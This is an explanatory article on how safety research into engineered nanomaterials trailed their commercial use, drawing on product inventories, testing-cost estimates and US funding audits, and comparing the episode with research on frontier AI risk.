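# How Safety Research on Nanomaterials Fell Behind the Market, and What That Shows About AI

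## What are engineered nanomaterials, and why is their safety history compared with AI?

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is some 80,000 nanometres across. Examples include the silver particles that kill bacteria in some wound dressings, the titanium dioxide in many sunscreens, and carbon nanotubes, some of which resemble asbestos fibres in shape. In the 2000s, companies sold products containing such materials before toxicologists could say which of the materials were harmful, at what dose, or how to test them. People now often cite this history in debates about artificial intelligence, because AI companies also sell systems whose dangers researchers are still learning to measure.

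The definition includes the words "on purpose" because people have always breathed particles of this size. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2011) lists forest fires, sea spray and volcanoes among the natural sources, and welding fumes, diesel exhaust and cooking smoke among the accidental ones. Concern about environmental, health and safety (EHS) effects has centred on engineered particles.

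The upper limit of 100 nanometres is partly a legal convenience. Size is the only feature all nanomaterials share, according to *25 years of research and regulation*, a 2025 review by Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues. It was written mostly by officials of the European Commission and the OECD, the intergovernmental body that agrees chemical test methods. Effects peculiar to the nanoscale appear near the bottom of the range and differ from one chemical to another, but nothing abrupt happens at 100 nanometres, and the pharmaceutical industry uses a cut-off of 1,000. Most powders also contain a mixture of sizes, and small particles tend to clump into larger ones, so a legal definition has to specify what share of the particles must be small and whether a clump counts as one particle or many.

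### What changes when a material is made very small

The most basic change is that the same mass has more surface area. A sphere of diameter d has a surface area of πd² and a volume of πd³/6, so a gram of equal spheres with density ρ has a total surface area of 6/(ρd). Silver has a density of 10.5 grams per cubic centimetre. One gram of silver spheres 10 micrometres (10,000 nanometres) wide, about the size of a fine dust grain, therefore has a total surface area of about 570 square centimetres, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper. If the spheres are 10 nanometres wide, the same gram has a surface area of about 57 square metres, the floor area of a small flat.

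When a material is divided into particles a thousandth of their original diameter, its total surface area grows a thousandfold and the number of particles grows a billionfold, while its mass stays the same. Toxicologists usually state a dose in milligrams, but two samples with the same mass and chemistry can expose a lung to very different amounts of surface area for it to react with.

Smaller particles tend to be more reactive because a larger share of their atoms lie at the surface. An atom inside a solid has neighbours on all sides, while a surface atom has some bonds free to react with whatever touches it. In a silver sphere 10 micrometres wide, roughly one atom in 6,000 lies at the surface, compared with about one in six in a sphere 10 nanometres wide. Chemists use this reactivity in catalysts and to treat contaminated groundwater, but the Congressional Research Service also cites experiments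 in which the reactivity of some nanoparticles damaged cells in animals. Size can also change other properties, such as colour. Gold particles a few tens of nanometres wide turn water red because at that size the metal's electrons absorb and scatter light differently.

According to Rasmussen and colleagues, certain nanoparticles can also pass through barriers that stop larger particles, including the lining of the lung, the wall of the gut and the placenta. Researchers have documented particles moving from the lungs into the bloodstream, and from the olfactory bulb, the structure behind the nose that processes smell, into the rest of the brain. The particles may therefore damage organs far from where they entered the body. Drug developers would like to use the same ability to carry medicine past the blood-brain barrier and into a tumour.

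Nanoscale materials are not necessarily toxic. Rasmussen and colleagues cite tests of metals and metal oxides in which the nanoscale form was more toxic than the larger one, and others in which it was not. A particle's surroundings also matter. In blood or pond water, nanoparticles pick up a coating of other molecules, called a corona, and their properties may keep changing over time. The particle that reaches a cell can therefore differ considerably from the one that left the factory. This variety is a serious problem for regulators, because one chemical formula may correspond to many nanomaterials with different sizes, shapes and coatings, and finding one of them safe does not necessarily mean the others are.

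### Hazard, exposure and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, which people mix up in ordinary speech. Hazard is the harm a material can do to a body or an ecosystem. Exposure is how much of the material reaches that body or ecosystem. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm, given both the hazard and the exposure.

Nanoscale silver shows the difference between hazard and risk. It is sold because it kills microbes, and that is also its hazard. In a wound dressing, it kills unwanted bacteria. Manufacturers have also put it into clothing and washing machines, and some of that silver can wash down the drain to a treatment plant that relies on living bacteria to break down organic matter and remove nitrogen. The hazard is the same in both places, but the exposure and the organisms exposed are different. Estimating the risk to the treatment plant requires knowing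 how much silver washes out of the products, what form it arrives in, and how much of it the useful bacteria can tolerate. Silver particles locked inside solid plastic would pose almost no risk as long as the plastic held together.

Much of the early argument about nanomaterials concerned exposure. The Congressional Research Service describes a camp of people who thought the worries were overstated. They pointed out that manufacturers often embed nanomaterials in other materials, that a semiconductor may have nanoscale features without containing loose particles, that many particles clump together in the environment, and that a nanomaterial may replace a substance with known and serious risks. These reasonable points rule out blanket alarm about the technology, but they are also claims about quantities. Laboratories have to measure whether a coating sheds particles as it wears, or whether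 a composite releases them when someone saws or burns it.

For years, researchers lacked the measurements needed to assess the risks of nanomaterials. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that a rigorous assessment of the level of risk was not yet possible, and called for precautions to protect workers, the public and the environment in the meantime. In 2008 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology still considered such an assessment premature because adequate tools were not yet in place. Both bodies found too little evidence to say whether nanomaterials were safe or dangerous.

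### From the first programmes to the 2004 report

The United States was the first country to organise public funding for nanotechnology. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal agencies' nanotechnology research, at the White House in March 1999. *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) recounts that President Clinton announced the programme in January 2000. Japan and South Korea followed with programmes in 2001, and the European Community, Germany, China and Taiwan in 2002. In December 2003, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act gave the American programme a long-term basis in law. Roco is describing a programme he created, and he presents it as a success, but his dates show how quickly governments committed to nanotechnology.

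Products were reaching the market in the same years. Roco remembers people in the field asking in 2000 when the first ones would appear. In a sense, some were already on sale, since sunscreen makers had begun using very fine titanium dioxide and zinc oxide in the 1990s. Stain-resistant trousers and tennis balls with a nanoscale barrier layer followed in the early 2000s. These products were far from the revolution in industry the NNI's founders envisioned, but they brought engineered nanomaterials into ordinary homes. By the start of 2011, more than 1,000 nanotechnology products were reportedly on sale.

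Questions about safety arose before any accident, and the Congressional Research Service dates them to the launch of the NNI. In Britain, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the whole field. They published their findings in July 2004 as *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. The academies expected many benefits from nanotechnologies. They traced the uncertainty about health and the environment to one small area, nanoparticles, and saw an immediate need for research there.

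The academies' main research proposal was an interdisciplinary centre to study the toxicity of nanoparticles and their behaviour in the environment. Until more was known, they wanted industry to keep manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes out of the environment as far as possible. Factories and laboratories were to treat these materials as if they were hazardous and reduce the amounts in their waste. The academies also wanted to ban spreading free nanoparticles (those not fixed inside another material) to clean up polluted land until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, counted cleaning soil and groundwater with iron nanoparticles among the technology's promising uses.

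Newspapers at the time covered a different fear, "grey goo". The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term in 1986 for imaginary machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. Engineered nanomaterials cannot copy themselves, and the concern about them is one of ordinary toxicology, namely what a dust or fibre does after someone inhales, swallows or spills it.

The British government's 2005 reply bears on the comparison with AI because it accepted the cheap recommendations and rejected outright the expensive one, a research centre. *UK pledges to review nanotechnology regulations*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, reports that the government promised to assess the existing controls on releases into the environment, check that public health safeguards were robust, and work with European partners on guidance for medicines and medical devices.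 Instead of the centre, a coordination group of research councils and government departments would commission the research. *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, a post about the reply on the blog Soft Machines, called it unlikely that such a group could make the research councils set any money aside.

Ann Dowling, the engineer who chaired the academies' inquiry, asks in BioEd Online's *Britain baulks funding safety research* why the government needs so long to support research that it calls urgent.

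The complaint persisted in 2006, when the Royal Society wrote that many of the agreed research priorities still had no targeted funding, while the number of products on the market was increasing. It acknowledged that there was now funding for the basic measurement of nanoparticles, on which later work would depend. The society also explained that ordinary research grants would not fill the gap, because scientists propose whatever interests them, and a problem that lies between toxicology, chemistry and engineering may attract no proposals. A centre with a directed programme could assign the work, even if it were only a network of laboratories.

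In March 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, the government's most senior independent advisers on science policy, made much the same criticism. Nanowerk's *UK government body criticizes lack of nanotechnology risk research* (2007) reports on the Council's review, which was published with 173 pages of evidence. According to CORDIS's *UK Government must do more to encourage nano safety research*, the review also warned that Britain could not take an effective part in international collaborations without a substantial research effort at home. The review came two years and eight months after the academies called the need immediate.

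### The precedent claim

People who compare engineered nanomaterials with AI argue that the materials were sold faster than their risks were studied, and that AI may be repeating the pattern. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley made this comparison in 2023.

The first half of the claim describes a gap in knowledge and does not assert that nanomaterials injured large numbers of people. Such gaps are not unusual. Cars, for example, were on the roads long before anyone had measured what their exhaust did to the air. Nanotechnology is different because the warning came early and from inside the establishment, when governments were already paying for research and could have directed more of it towards safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, scientists in 2011 knew enough about the useful properties of certain nanomaterials, and about how to manufacture them, for companies to develop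 products, but information about possible harm remained scarce. Companies needed to know how to make a useful product before they could sell it, but they could often sell it without knowing whether it was harmful.

The British academic David Collingridge had described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows which changes are needed. By the time its effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. The academies' advice of 2004 addressed both sides. Research would help regulators learn sooner what to do, and keeping loose particles out of soil and water would keep it possible to act on that knowledge, since nobody can recover nanoparticles from a river. Collingridge put more weight on the second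 approach, because he doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well and preferred decisions that people could correct later at low cost.

The second half of the claim concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the research that measures or explains their dangers, which may be called AI risk science. Two branches of that research, evaluations and interpretability, matter most for the comparison. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a hundred pieces of software with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into, or place it in a situation where lying would help it finish a task and record how often it lies. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. This is needed because developers run a training process that adjusts billions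 of numbers until the outputs improve, rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line, and can end up with a product that works well but that they cannot fully explain.

AI safety research loosely resembles toxicology. An evaluation is like a hazard test, and interpretability is like the study of how a particle injures a cell. The equivalent of exposure is who uses a model, for what purpose, and with which safeguards. Testing the model in a laboratory cannot provide that information, just as testing nanosilver on bacteria in a dish cannot show how much silver leaves a washing machine.

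## How far did safety research trail the market?

Research lag is the time or amount by which safety research trails a technology's commercial use. Nobody measured it directly for engineered nanomaterials. People inferred it from the number of products on sale, forecasts of the market's value, and an estimate of how long it would take to test the materials companies were already making. The market forecasts, though they gave the most striking figures, are the least informative about safety.

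Choi and Ramachandran (2009) report in *Review of the OSHA Framework for Oversight of Occupational Environments* that scientists published about 30,000 papers on nanotechnology in 2005 but only about 64 on its health and safety, or roughly one in 470. The safety total rose to 110 in 2006. The ratio alone does not show that safety research was late, because much of nanotechnology is physics and electronics that will never expose anyone to loose particles. Stronger evidence is that most of the safety papers dealt with only a few materials, such as ceramic nanoparticles, while companies were already making hundreds.

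### Counting the products

The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, started the best-known count, the Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory, in 2005. It began as a PDF with 54 entries and went online the next year. Vance, Kuiken and colleagues (2015), in *Nanotechnology in the real world*, report 356 products in 2006, 580 in 2007, 803 in 2008 and 1,015 in 2009. Their team, which included Wilson Center staff, began rebuilding the inventory in 2012, and by March 2015 it listed 1,814 products from 622 companies in 32 countries.

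The curators of the rebuilt inventory listed a product if consumers could readily buy it, the manufacturer or another source claimed that it contained nanomaterials, and the claim seemed reasonable to the staff. They gathered information mainly from the websites of manufacturers and retailers, news sites, blogs and patents, and from product labels when they could find them. They did not have to test products for nanomaterials, so a maker who put "nano" on a label for its sales appeal could get a product onto the list without using any, provided that the claim looked plausible. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, worded its description accordingly. Its report *Nanotechnology* (2008) says that the Wilson Center had identified over 500 consumer products that "may contain" nanoscale materials.

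Vance and colleagues addressed this by grading the claims. They graded a product "unsupported claim" if only marketing supported its claim. It moved up a grade if the manufacturer supplied evidence, such as a datasheet with electron microscope images or a distribution of particle sizes, and up again if a third party confirmed this. The top grade required compelling information from several sources, such as scientific papers or patents. About 71 per cent of the graded products stayed at "unsupported", and only nine reached the top. Unsupported claims may still be true, but about half of all the entries did not identify the nanomaterial in the product, so a toxicologist who wanted to check its safety would not have known what to test.

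The team also opened the inventory to outside contributors, hoping that researchers and companies would fill in the missing data. People requested 557 accounts, but only about ten users from outside the project suggested any changes.

From 2009 the curators archived products that had left the market or whose makers no longer mentioned nanotechnology, and by 2015 they had archived 34 per cent of the entries. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point, but its headline total of 1,814 appears to include the archived products. According to the text, the inventory had 1,314 entries in 2011 and the team then added 500, which makes 1,814 without subtracting the 489 it archived over the same period. If so, only about 1,200 products were current in 2015. The growth of the list also reflects how hard the curators looked. They collected no data in 2010 or 2011, then added 426 products in 2012,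 when the new team set out to find them.

Counting claims can miss products as well as inflate the total. Vance and colleagues believe that their inventory grossly underrepresents electronics, because phones and computers contain nanoscale components that their makers do not advertise. *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products* (2011) cites Andrew Maynard, then at the University of Michigan, as saying that manufacturers were increasingly dropping references to nanomaterials from packaging and websites. US law did not require them to label such products. If a manufacturer removed the word "nano" from a face cream's label and website without changing the ingredients, the cream could disappear from the current list even though its users' exposure was the same.

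Other databases give very different totals. A 2025 comparison, *Toward Product Safety and Circularity*, lists more than 10,860 products in the largest database, more than 5,000 in the Danish Nanodatabase and more than 1,600 in the Wilson Center's inventory. Because one method can find almost seven times as many products as another, no single total is a precise measure of the market.

A larger limitation is that the inventory counts each product once, whatever its size or nanomaterial content. In the 2015 inventory, about 24 per cent of products advertised silver, more than any other nanomaterial, although the world produced only 2 per cent as much nanoscale silver by weight as titanium dioxide. Vance and colleagues accept Berube and colleagues' 2010 criticism that the original inventory contained almost nothing about doses. Of the 770 products they examined for likely routes of exposure,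 58 per cent would mainly expose the skin, and 25 per cent, including sprays and hair dryers, could release particles that a user might inhale, but the amounts remained unknown. As late as 2013, *Towards a Consensus View on Understanding Nanomaterials Hazards and Managing Exposure* found no systematic tests of how much nanomaterial consumer goods released in real use.

The inventory is therefore good evidence that companies were marketing many kinds of nanotechnology products by 2006 or 2007, before anyone had measured what those products released. It does not reliably show how fast the market grew, and it cannot show how much nanomaterial people took in.

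### Forecasts in the trillions

Market forecasts were far larger. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation estimated that the world market for nanotechnology products would be worth $1 trillion in 2015. Lux Research, a market analysis firm, later forecast $2.6 trillion for 2014. *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research* (Schmidt, 2009) reports that the firm by then expected more than $3.1 trillion by 2015.

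These sums are the value of whole products that contain some nanotechnology. Michael Berger criticizes this method in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*. He quotes an example from the consultancy Cientifica, whose own forecast was $2.95 trillion. In the example, a drug costs $100 per dose and contains nanomaterial worth 10 cents. The forecast includes the full $100, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. Lux also estimated the market for the materials themselves, at $413 million in 2005 and about $3.6 billion in 2010. Its forecast for 2010 for all products that nanotechnology would affect was roughly $1.5 trillion, more than 400 times as much.

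An economist may reasonably count the whole drug, since the 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial may be what makes it work. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* defends such wider measures, but also reports another forecast that put global nanotechnology sales at only $26 billion in 2015. For a toxicologist, however, the price of a product does not measure exposure. Much of the forecast growth was also in goods that release few particles. Lux expected nanotechnology to enter half of all electronics and information technology output by 2014, but only 4 per cent of output in manufacturing and materials.

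Spending on safety research can look negligible or fairly generous, depending on which market figure it is compared with. US agencies reported spending $37.7 million on it in 2006. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the $50 billion of products that GAO cites for the same year, but about 9 per cent of Lux's figure for worldwide sales of nanomaterials in 2005.

Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether the forecasts came true. Shaastra's *Why nanotechnology is BIG* cites a market research firm's estimate of $130 billion for 2024, far below what forecasters had promised for 2014. Counting every phone with a nanoscale chip could still bring the total to a trillion. Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, considers the phrase "nanotechnology market" close to meaningless if it covers everything from cosmetics to semiconductors. The forecasts show how much investors and governments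 expected from the technology, which helps explain the hurry to sell it, but they do not provide a usable estimate of the lag.

### How long would the tests take?

Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009), in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation*, tried to estimate how much money and how many years it would take to clear the backlog of untested nanomaterials already in use in the United States. They also asked whether a young industry could reasonably pay for the testing.

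The researchers collected data on the size and R&D spending of 329 American nanotechnology firms. Choi and Ramachandran's review of workplace regulation also describes a database of 329 firms, 53 publicly traded and 276 private. The review cites an online list of 265 nanomaterials in production, but treats that number as a minimum. The list left out about a third of known manufacturers because they did not describe their particles.

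The firms did not publish what they spent on nanomaterials or on investigating their hazards. According to Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009), the researchers therefore used hypothetical scenarios in which companies of different sizes spent different amounts. The researchers took the price of each test from figures in REACH, the European Union's law on the registration and safety of chemicals.

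Choi and colleagues' estimate of the total cost of testing existing nanomaterials depends mostly on assumptions about the materials. Testing would cost $249 million if they are largely safe and mainly need simple screening tests, and $1.18 billion if every one needs long-term tests on live animals. Using a middle estimate of corporate R&D and a plausible level of spending on hazard tests, they found that thorough testing of all existing nanomaterials would take 34 to 53 years.

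The model is a simple division:

**years = total testing cost ÷ (annual corporate R&D × share of R&D spent on testing)**

If the 34 to 53 years refer to the $1.18 billion programme, as the word "thorough" suggests, then companies would be spending between $22 million (1,180 ÷ 53) and $35 million (1,180 ÷ 34) a year on tests. Choi and Ramachandran report that corporations worldwide spent $5.34 billion on nanotechnology R&D in 2006 and that American companies accounted for 37 per cent of this, or $1.98 billion. Annual spending on tests would equal between 1.1 and 1.8 per cent of that American total.

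Suppose American companies spend $1.98 billion a year on R&D and put 1.5 per cent of it, or $29.7 million, into testing. At that rate, $1.18 billion of testing would take about 40 years, which is within the published range. The R&D total and the 1.5 per cent are back-calculated for illustration and are not the study's own inputs. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Total testing cost | Annual R&D | Share spent on testing | Years |
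|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | $1.18 billion | $1.98 billion | 1.5% | 40 |
| Mainly screening tests | $249 million | $1.98 billion | 1.5% | 8 |
| Testing cost 40% lower | $708 million | $1.98 billion | 1.5% | 24 |
| Testing share doubled | $1.18 billion | $1.98 billion | 3% | 20 |
| Testing share of 1% | $1.18 billion | $1.98 billion | 1% | 60 |
| Only R&D on manufacturing and materials | $1.18 billion | $574 million | 1.5% | 137 |

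The time rises in proportion to the cost, and it doubles if either the R&D budget or the testing share is halved. The testing share is the least certain input, because companies did not disclose it, but it is also the one a government could raise by law. The R&D figure depends on who is expected to pay. About 54 per cent of corporate nanotechnology funding went to electronics and information technology, and a chip maker has little reason to pay for tests on another company's silver particles. The last row of the table excludes such firms and assumes that manufacturing and materials had the same 29 per cent share of R&D in the United States as worldwide.

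The cost input depends on which tests a regulator demands. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that a short toxicity test on freshwater invertebrates in sediment costs $36,200, while a test that follows fish through their life cycle costs $835,400 (EPA, 2026). Adding or removing one long test can therefore change the bill for a material more than many small refinements.

The formula also leaves out growth in the market. If the $1.18 billion covers 265 materials, thorough testing costs about $4.5 million for each, and $29.7 million a year pays for six or seven of them. If companies introduced seven new materials a year, the backlog would never shrink. Choi and colleagues warn that new nanomaterials will lengthen the delay. But budgets can also grow. If spending on tests rose by 10 per cent a year and no new materials appeared, the 40 years would fall to about 17. Any forecast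 of when the work would end would have to include both kinds of growth, so the published range is best read as a measure of how far the cost of testing exceeded the budget in about 2009. The calculation also covers only money, although toxicologists still lacked reliable test methods for many nanomaterials.

### Testing in tiers, and who should pay

Choi and colleagues used these figures to argue against running every test on every nanomaterial. They supported tiered testing, in which all materials go through a first round of cheaper tests and only those that raise concern move on to long animal studies. An interdisciplinary workshop whose conclusions appeared in a 2007 *Meeting Report* had already recommended eventually using screening, mostly on cells in a dish, to decide which materials needed fuller evaluation.

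Screening materials first could save much of the money and time. If screening every material costs $249 million, the study's lower figure, and one in five then needs the full programme, the full testing would cost a fifth of $1.18 billion, or $236 million. The total would be $485 million, and at $29.7 million a year the work would take about 16 years instead of 40. In a passage quoted by the law blog Technology Law Source, Choi and colleagues calculate a smaller saving, of about 40 per cent of total costs, from a less stringent approach that still takes health risks seriously.

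American regulators had to assess the risks without enough money to do so, and companies did not have to give them their data. Choi and colleagues examined what would happen if industry had to do the testing, as it does under REACH. In Nanowerk's *Study suggests new regulations needed to govern nanotechnology risks* (2009), Kandlikar and his colleagues proposed sorting materials by likely human exposure as well as by toxicity. This would focus companies' money on the materials that matter most and free regulators to check the companies' work. Kandlikar expected political resistance in the United States, where voluntary programmes had been normal for years.

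Tiered testing depends on good information for sorting the materials. A screening test that misses a slow-acting hazard classifies a dangerous material as safe, and participants in the 2007 workshop noted that many of the tests still needed development or validation for nanoparticles. Sorting by exposure requires knowing which products contain a material and how much of it they release, and the product inventories lacked that information. Tiered testing was still the better plan, because otherwise many materials would have waited decades for any test, but its first tier also needed research.

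Industry objected to the cost. If the 329 firms had split the bill equally, each would have paid about $757,000 for the cheaper programme and $3.6 million for the thorough one. About half of the companies in an earlier count of 441 were small, with 5 to 249 employees. A large chemical company could afford its share, but a start-up with one material and no sales might have to close. The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, objected to the cost of complying with regulations in a letter to Congress, although the environmental group EDF points out that those regulations had not yet been proposed.

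Legal Planet's *Getting Serious About Toxicity Testing*, a post on an environmental law blog, says nobody knew how testing would affect small firms. It cites the owner of one small firm who wanted testing to be legally required. Large companies often contract out nanomaterial development to small suppliers like hers, which could neither afford the tests nor force its customers to pay for them. A mandate would have justified including the cost in her contracts. This is one entrepreneur's view, and a mandate would not help a firm with no large customers in this way. For those firms, the post proposes public loans, which a company would repay with a return if its material became profitable. Otherwise, the manufacturer would pay for testing and probably pass the cost on to consumers.

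The objection is strongest against the $1.18 billion programme and much weaker against a first round of screening. It is about who should pay and how much testing is enough, and it does not change the size of the backlog.

### The size of the lag

The product counts and the cost study together give a rough lower limit on how far safety research trailed the market. By 2006 or 2007 companies were marketing several hundred products as nanotechnology, and by 2009 American firms had at least a few hundred materials to test. Even on the most favourable assumption, that most of these materials were safe and needed little more than screening, testing them would have cost $249 million. At the $22 million to $35 million a year implied by the study's results, that work would have taken 7 to 11 years, during which companies would have gone on selling the materials and inventing new ones. Thorough tests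 of long-term effects would have taken decades on the same budgets.

Actual testing was no faster. An OECD programme that divided the testing of selected nanomaterials among its members took seven years, with results appearing in 2015 (Foss Hansen, Hjorth and colleagues, 2016). Two years later, *Towards a more effective and efficient governance and regulation of nanomaterials* still described a "great discrepancy" between the time a new nanomaterial took to reach the market and the time needed to assess its risks.

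## How much was spent on safety research, and who controlled the money?

Governments were the other possible source of money for safety research. In fiscal year 2006 the US government spent about $1.3 billion on nanotechnology research, and the NNI reported that $37.7 million of this, or 3 per cent, went to EHS research. GAO and the Wilson Center each reviewed the underlying projects and arrived at a smaller sum.

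Nobody could check industry's safety spending in the same way, because companies kept it private. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that American companies and venture capital funds put $3.7 billion into nanotechnology in 2008, nearly twice the government's $1.9 billion. A trade association and a campaign group told GAO that firms had little money for safety research because it brings in no revenue.

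### What the agencies counted

The NNI told agencies to report a project as EHS research if its "primary purpose" was to understand and address the risks of nanotechnology. For its 2008 audit, GAO read the abstracts or grant applications of 119 such projects at the five agencies that supplied 96 per cent of the money. When a project looked doubtful, the auditors asked the agency about it and changed their judgement if the agency could support its choice. They concluded that 97 projects, worth $30.5 million, met the definition and that the other 22, worth $6.5 million, were mainly about something else.

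The corrected share is about 2.3 per cent ($30.5 million of $1.3 billion). Adding the $1.6 million that smaller funders reported, which GAO did not audit, raises it to about 2.5 per cent.

Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, paid for 20 of the 22, including work on filters for water and gases and on treating contaminated soil. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, paid for the other two, in a line of research that included sensors for toxic gases. Research on better gas sensors may well help protect workers without showing whether the nanomaterials in the sensors are dangerous to the people who make them.

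The mistake began with a change in the reporting categories. Until 2004 the NNI sorted research under nine headings, one of which was "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement". In 2005 it introduced seven new headings and dropped that one, which left environmental work with only the category for the technology's dangers. Programme managers told GAO that they had put the clean-up projects there because no other category fit better. Neither the White House budget office nor the NNI's committee had explained how to divide a project with several purposes among the categories. GAO blamed the categories and the guidance, and did not accuse anyone of deliberately inflating the total.

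The official figure also left out some spending on safety research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no research budget for nanotechnology, but between 2004 and 2007 it used operating funds for 15 studies of health risks, including one on whether titanium dioxide from sunscreen passes through the skin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded work on nanoparticle drugs that also showed how toxic the particles were and whether they built up in tissue, but that money appeared under other headings because the work's main purpose was medical.

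John Marburger, the president's science adviser, accepted most of the audit but replied that the classification was "open to reasonable, different interpretations". He wrote that agencies already had more guidance on reporting this research than on perhaps any other field, and he doubted that more would improve coordination. The Department of Health and Human Services complained that GAO could have concentrated more on whether the funding was adequate. This was a fair point, because correcting the share from 3 per cent to 2.3 per cent does not show whether either was enough.

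### The Wilson Center's stricter count

In February 2008 the NNI listed 246 projects in its strategy for risk research and put their 2006 funding at $68 million. Two months later, Andrew Maynard called that figure "highly misleading" in testimony to the House science committee (Maynard 2008). Maynard, who would draw the comparison with AI fifteen years later, was then chief science adviser to the Wilson Center's nanotechnology project and had earlier co-chaired the NNI's own working group on risk.

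His team graded each project by reading its published abstract. A project was "highly relevant" only if most of the work was specifically and explicitly about risk, as in a NIOSH study of how carbon nanotubes damage the lungs. Research aimed at an application or at basic science could be of "substantial", "some" or "marginal" relevance. Many of the cancer therapies on the list fell into the middle two grades, as did a $4 million centre for water purification. The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which received $28.6 million a year by the team's estimate, was graded "marginal".

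Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant, and they received about $12.8 million in 2006. Based on the team's own inventory, which included projects the NNI had missed, the highly relevant total was $20.4 million.

| Count of US safety research, fiscal 2006 | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NNI, all 246 projects in its 2008 strategy | $68 million | 5.2% |
| NNI, official EHS total | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
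| GAO, projects confirmed as mainly about risk | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Maynard, highly relevant, wider inventory | $20.4 million | 1.6% |
| Maynard, highly relevant, NNI list only | $12.8 million | 1.0% |

Much of the disagreement is about how to count research that yields safety data along the way. Adding the substantially relevant projects on the NNI's list to the highly relevant ones brings Maynard's total to $28.9 million, close to GAO's. He agreed that the NNI was right to list all 246 projects, but objected that it had neither graded them by relevance nor shown what each one cost, so a reader could not tell a study of lung damage from work on a new microscope.

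GAO's $30.5 million is probably the best single figure, because it uses the NNI's own definition and the agencies had a chance to object. Maynard's count is useful as a narrower measure of how much research was meant to answer a regulator's questions, though he was also campaigning for a larger budget. In 2004, the National Cancer Institute began a five-year, $145 million programme to apply nanotechnology to cancer. That programme averaged $29 million a year, nearly as much as all the risk research that GAO could confirm.

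Maynard also estimated that European governments had spent $23.6 million on highly relevant research in 2006. His headline compared this with the American $12.8 million, which makes Europe's spending look almost twice as high. The $20.4 million from his wider inventory seems the fairer comparison, and the European total is about 16 per cent higher than that. But the European total may be too low, because it covers only the European Union's central fund and nine countries, including Britain.

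The difference in who controlled the money is more useful. The European Union, as a central funder, supplied $12.6 million, a little over half of the total. Britain, which had chosen a coordination group over a dedicated centre, was closer to the American pattern.

### More money, and the same reporting faults

Funding then rose quickly. The NNI's reported EHS funding reached about $90 million in 2010, roughly 5 per cent of a $1.9 billion nanotechnology budget. For fiscal 2012 the president asked Congress for $123.5 million, according to the National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012). The request was more than three times the $34.8 million of 2005.

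When GAO audited the 2010 figures, it found much the same problem. Seven agencies reported 236 projects worth $91.4 million. For 43 of them, worth $15.5 million, it was not clear that the research was mainly about risk. Again, some projects were about cleaning up contamination or detecting chemicals. Others tested nanoparticle drugs, and it was unclear how much of that work studied safety and how much studied whether the drug worked. NSF accounted for 20 of the 43 projects and about two-thirds of their funding. Its officials said they reported a project if it had some relevance to safety, which is a looser test than the official definition.

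Without those projects, the 2010 total is $76 million, or 4 per cent of the nanotechnology budget. About a sixth of the reported money was doubtful in both audits, so relabelling did not produce the growth. The table compares the projects GAO accepted in each year at the five agencies it audited both times.

| Agency | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF (basic science) | $14.7 million | $17.1 million |
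| NIH (medical research) | $5.6 million | $26.4 million |
| NIOSH (workplace safety) | $4.2 million | $9.7 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $3.6 million | $16.9 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (measurement) | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Total | $30.5 million | $71.7 million |

Some of NIH's increase was temporary, because the agency spent $8 million of economic stimulus money on EHS research in 2010. Inflation accounts for a little more of the rise. The increase was still large, and most of it went to agencies with a duty to protect health or the environment. NSF's share of the confirmed money at these five agencies fell from almost half to about a quarter.

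The figures remained hard to compare across agencies. NSF would split a project's cost between EHS research and other categories, while NIH had to put each project or subproject wholly in one category. NIOSH and the FDA counted all their nanotechnology research as EHS because it matched their missions. Some agencies reported what they were authorised to spend, and others reported what they had committed. NIH found its projects with a keyword search, which missed at least one. GAO had asked for better guidance in 2008, but the White House had issued none as of February 2012.

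### A programme without a budget

The agencies in the NNI pay for research from their own budgets, and the NNI itself is not a funding body. In 2006, 25 agencies took part, 13 had money for nanotechnology research, and eight spent some of it on studying risks. A subcommittee under the White House science office brought the agencies together, and below it a working group of 16 research and regulatory agencies dealt with health and environmental questions. GAO reports that the working group could not require an agency to study anything or to fund it properly. The NNI as a whole could not do so either.

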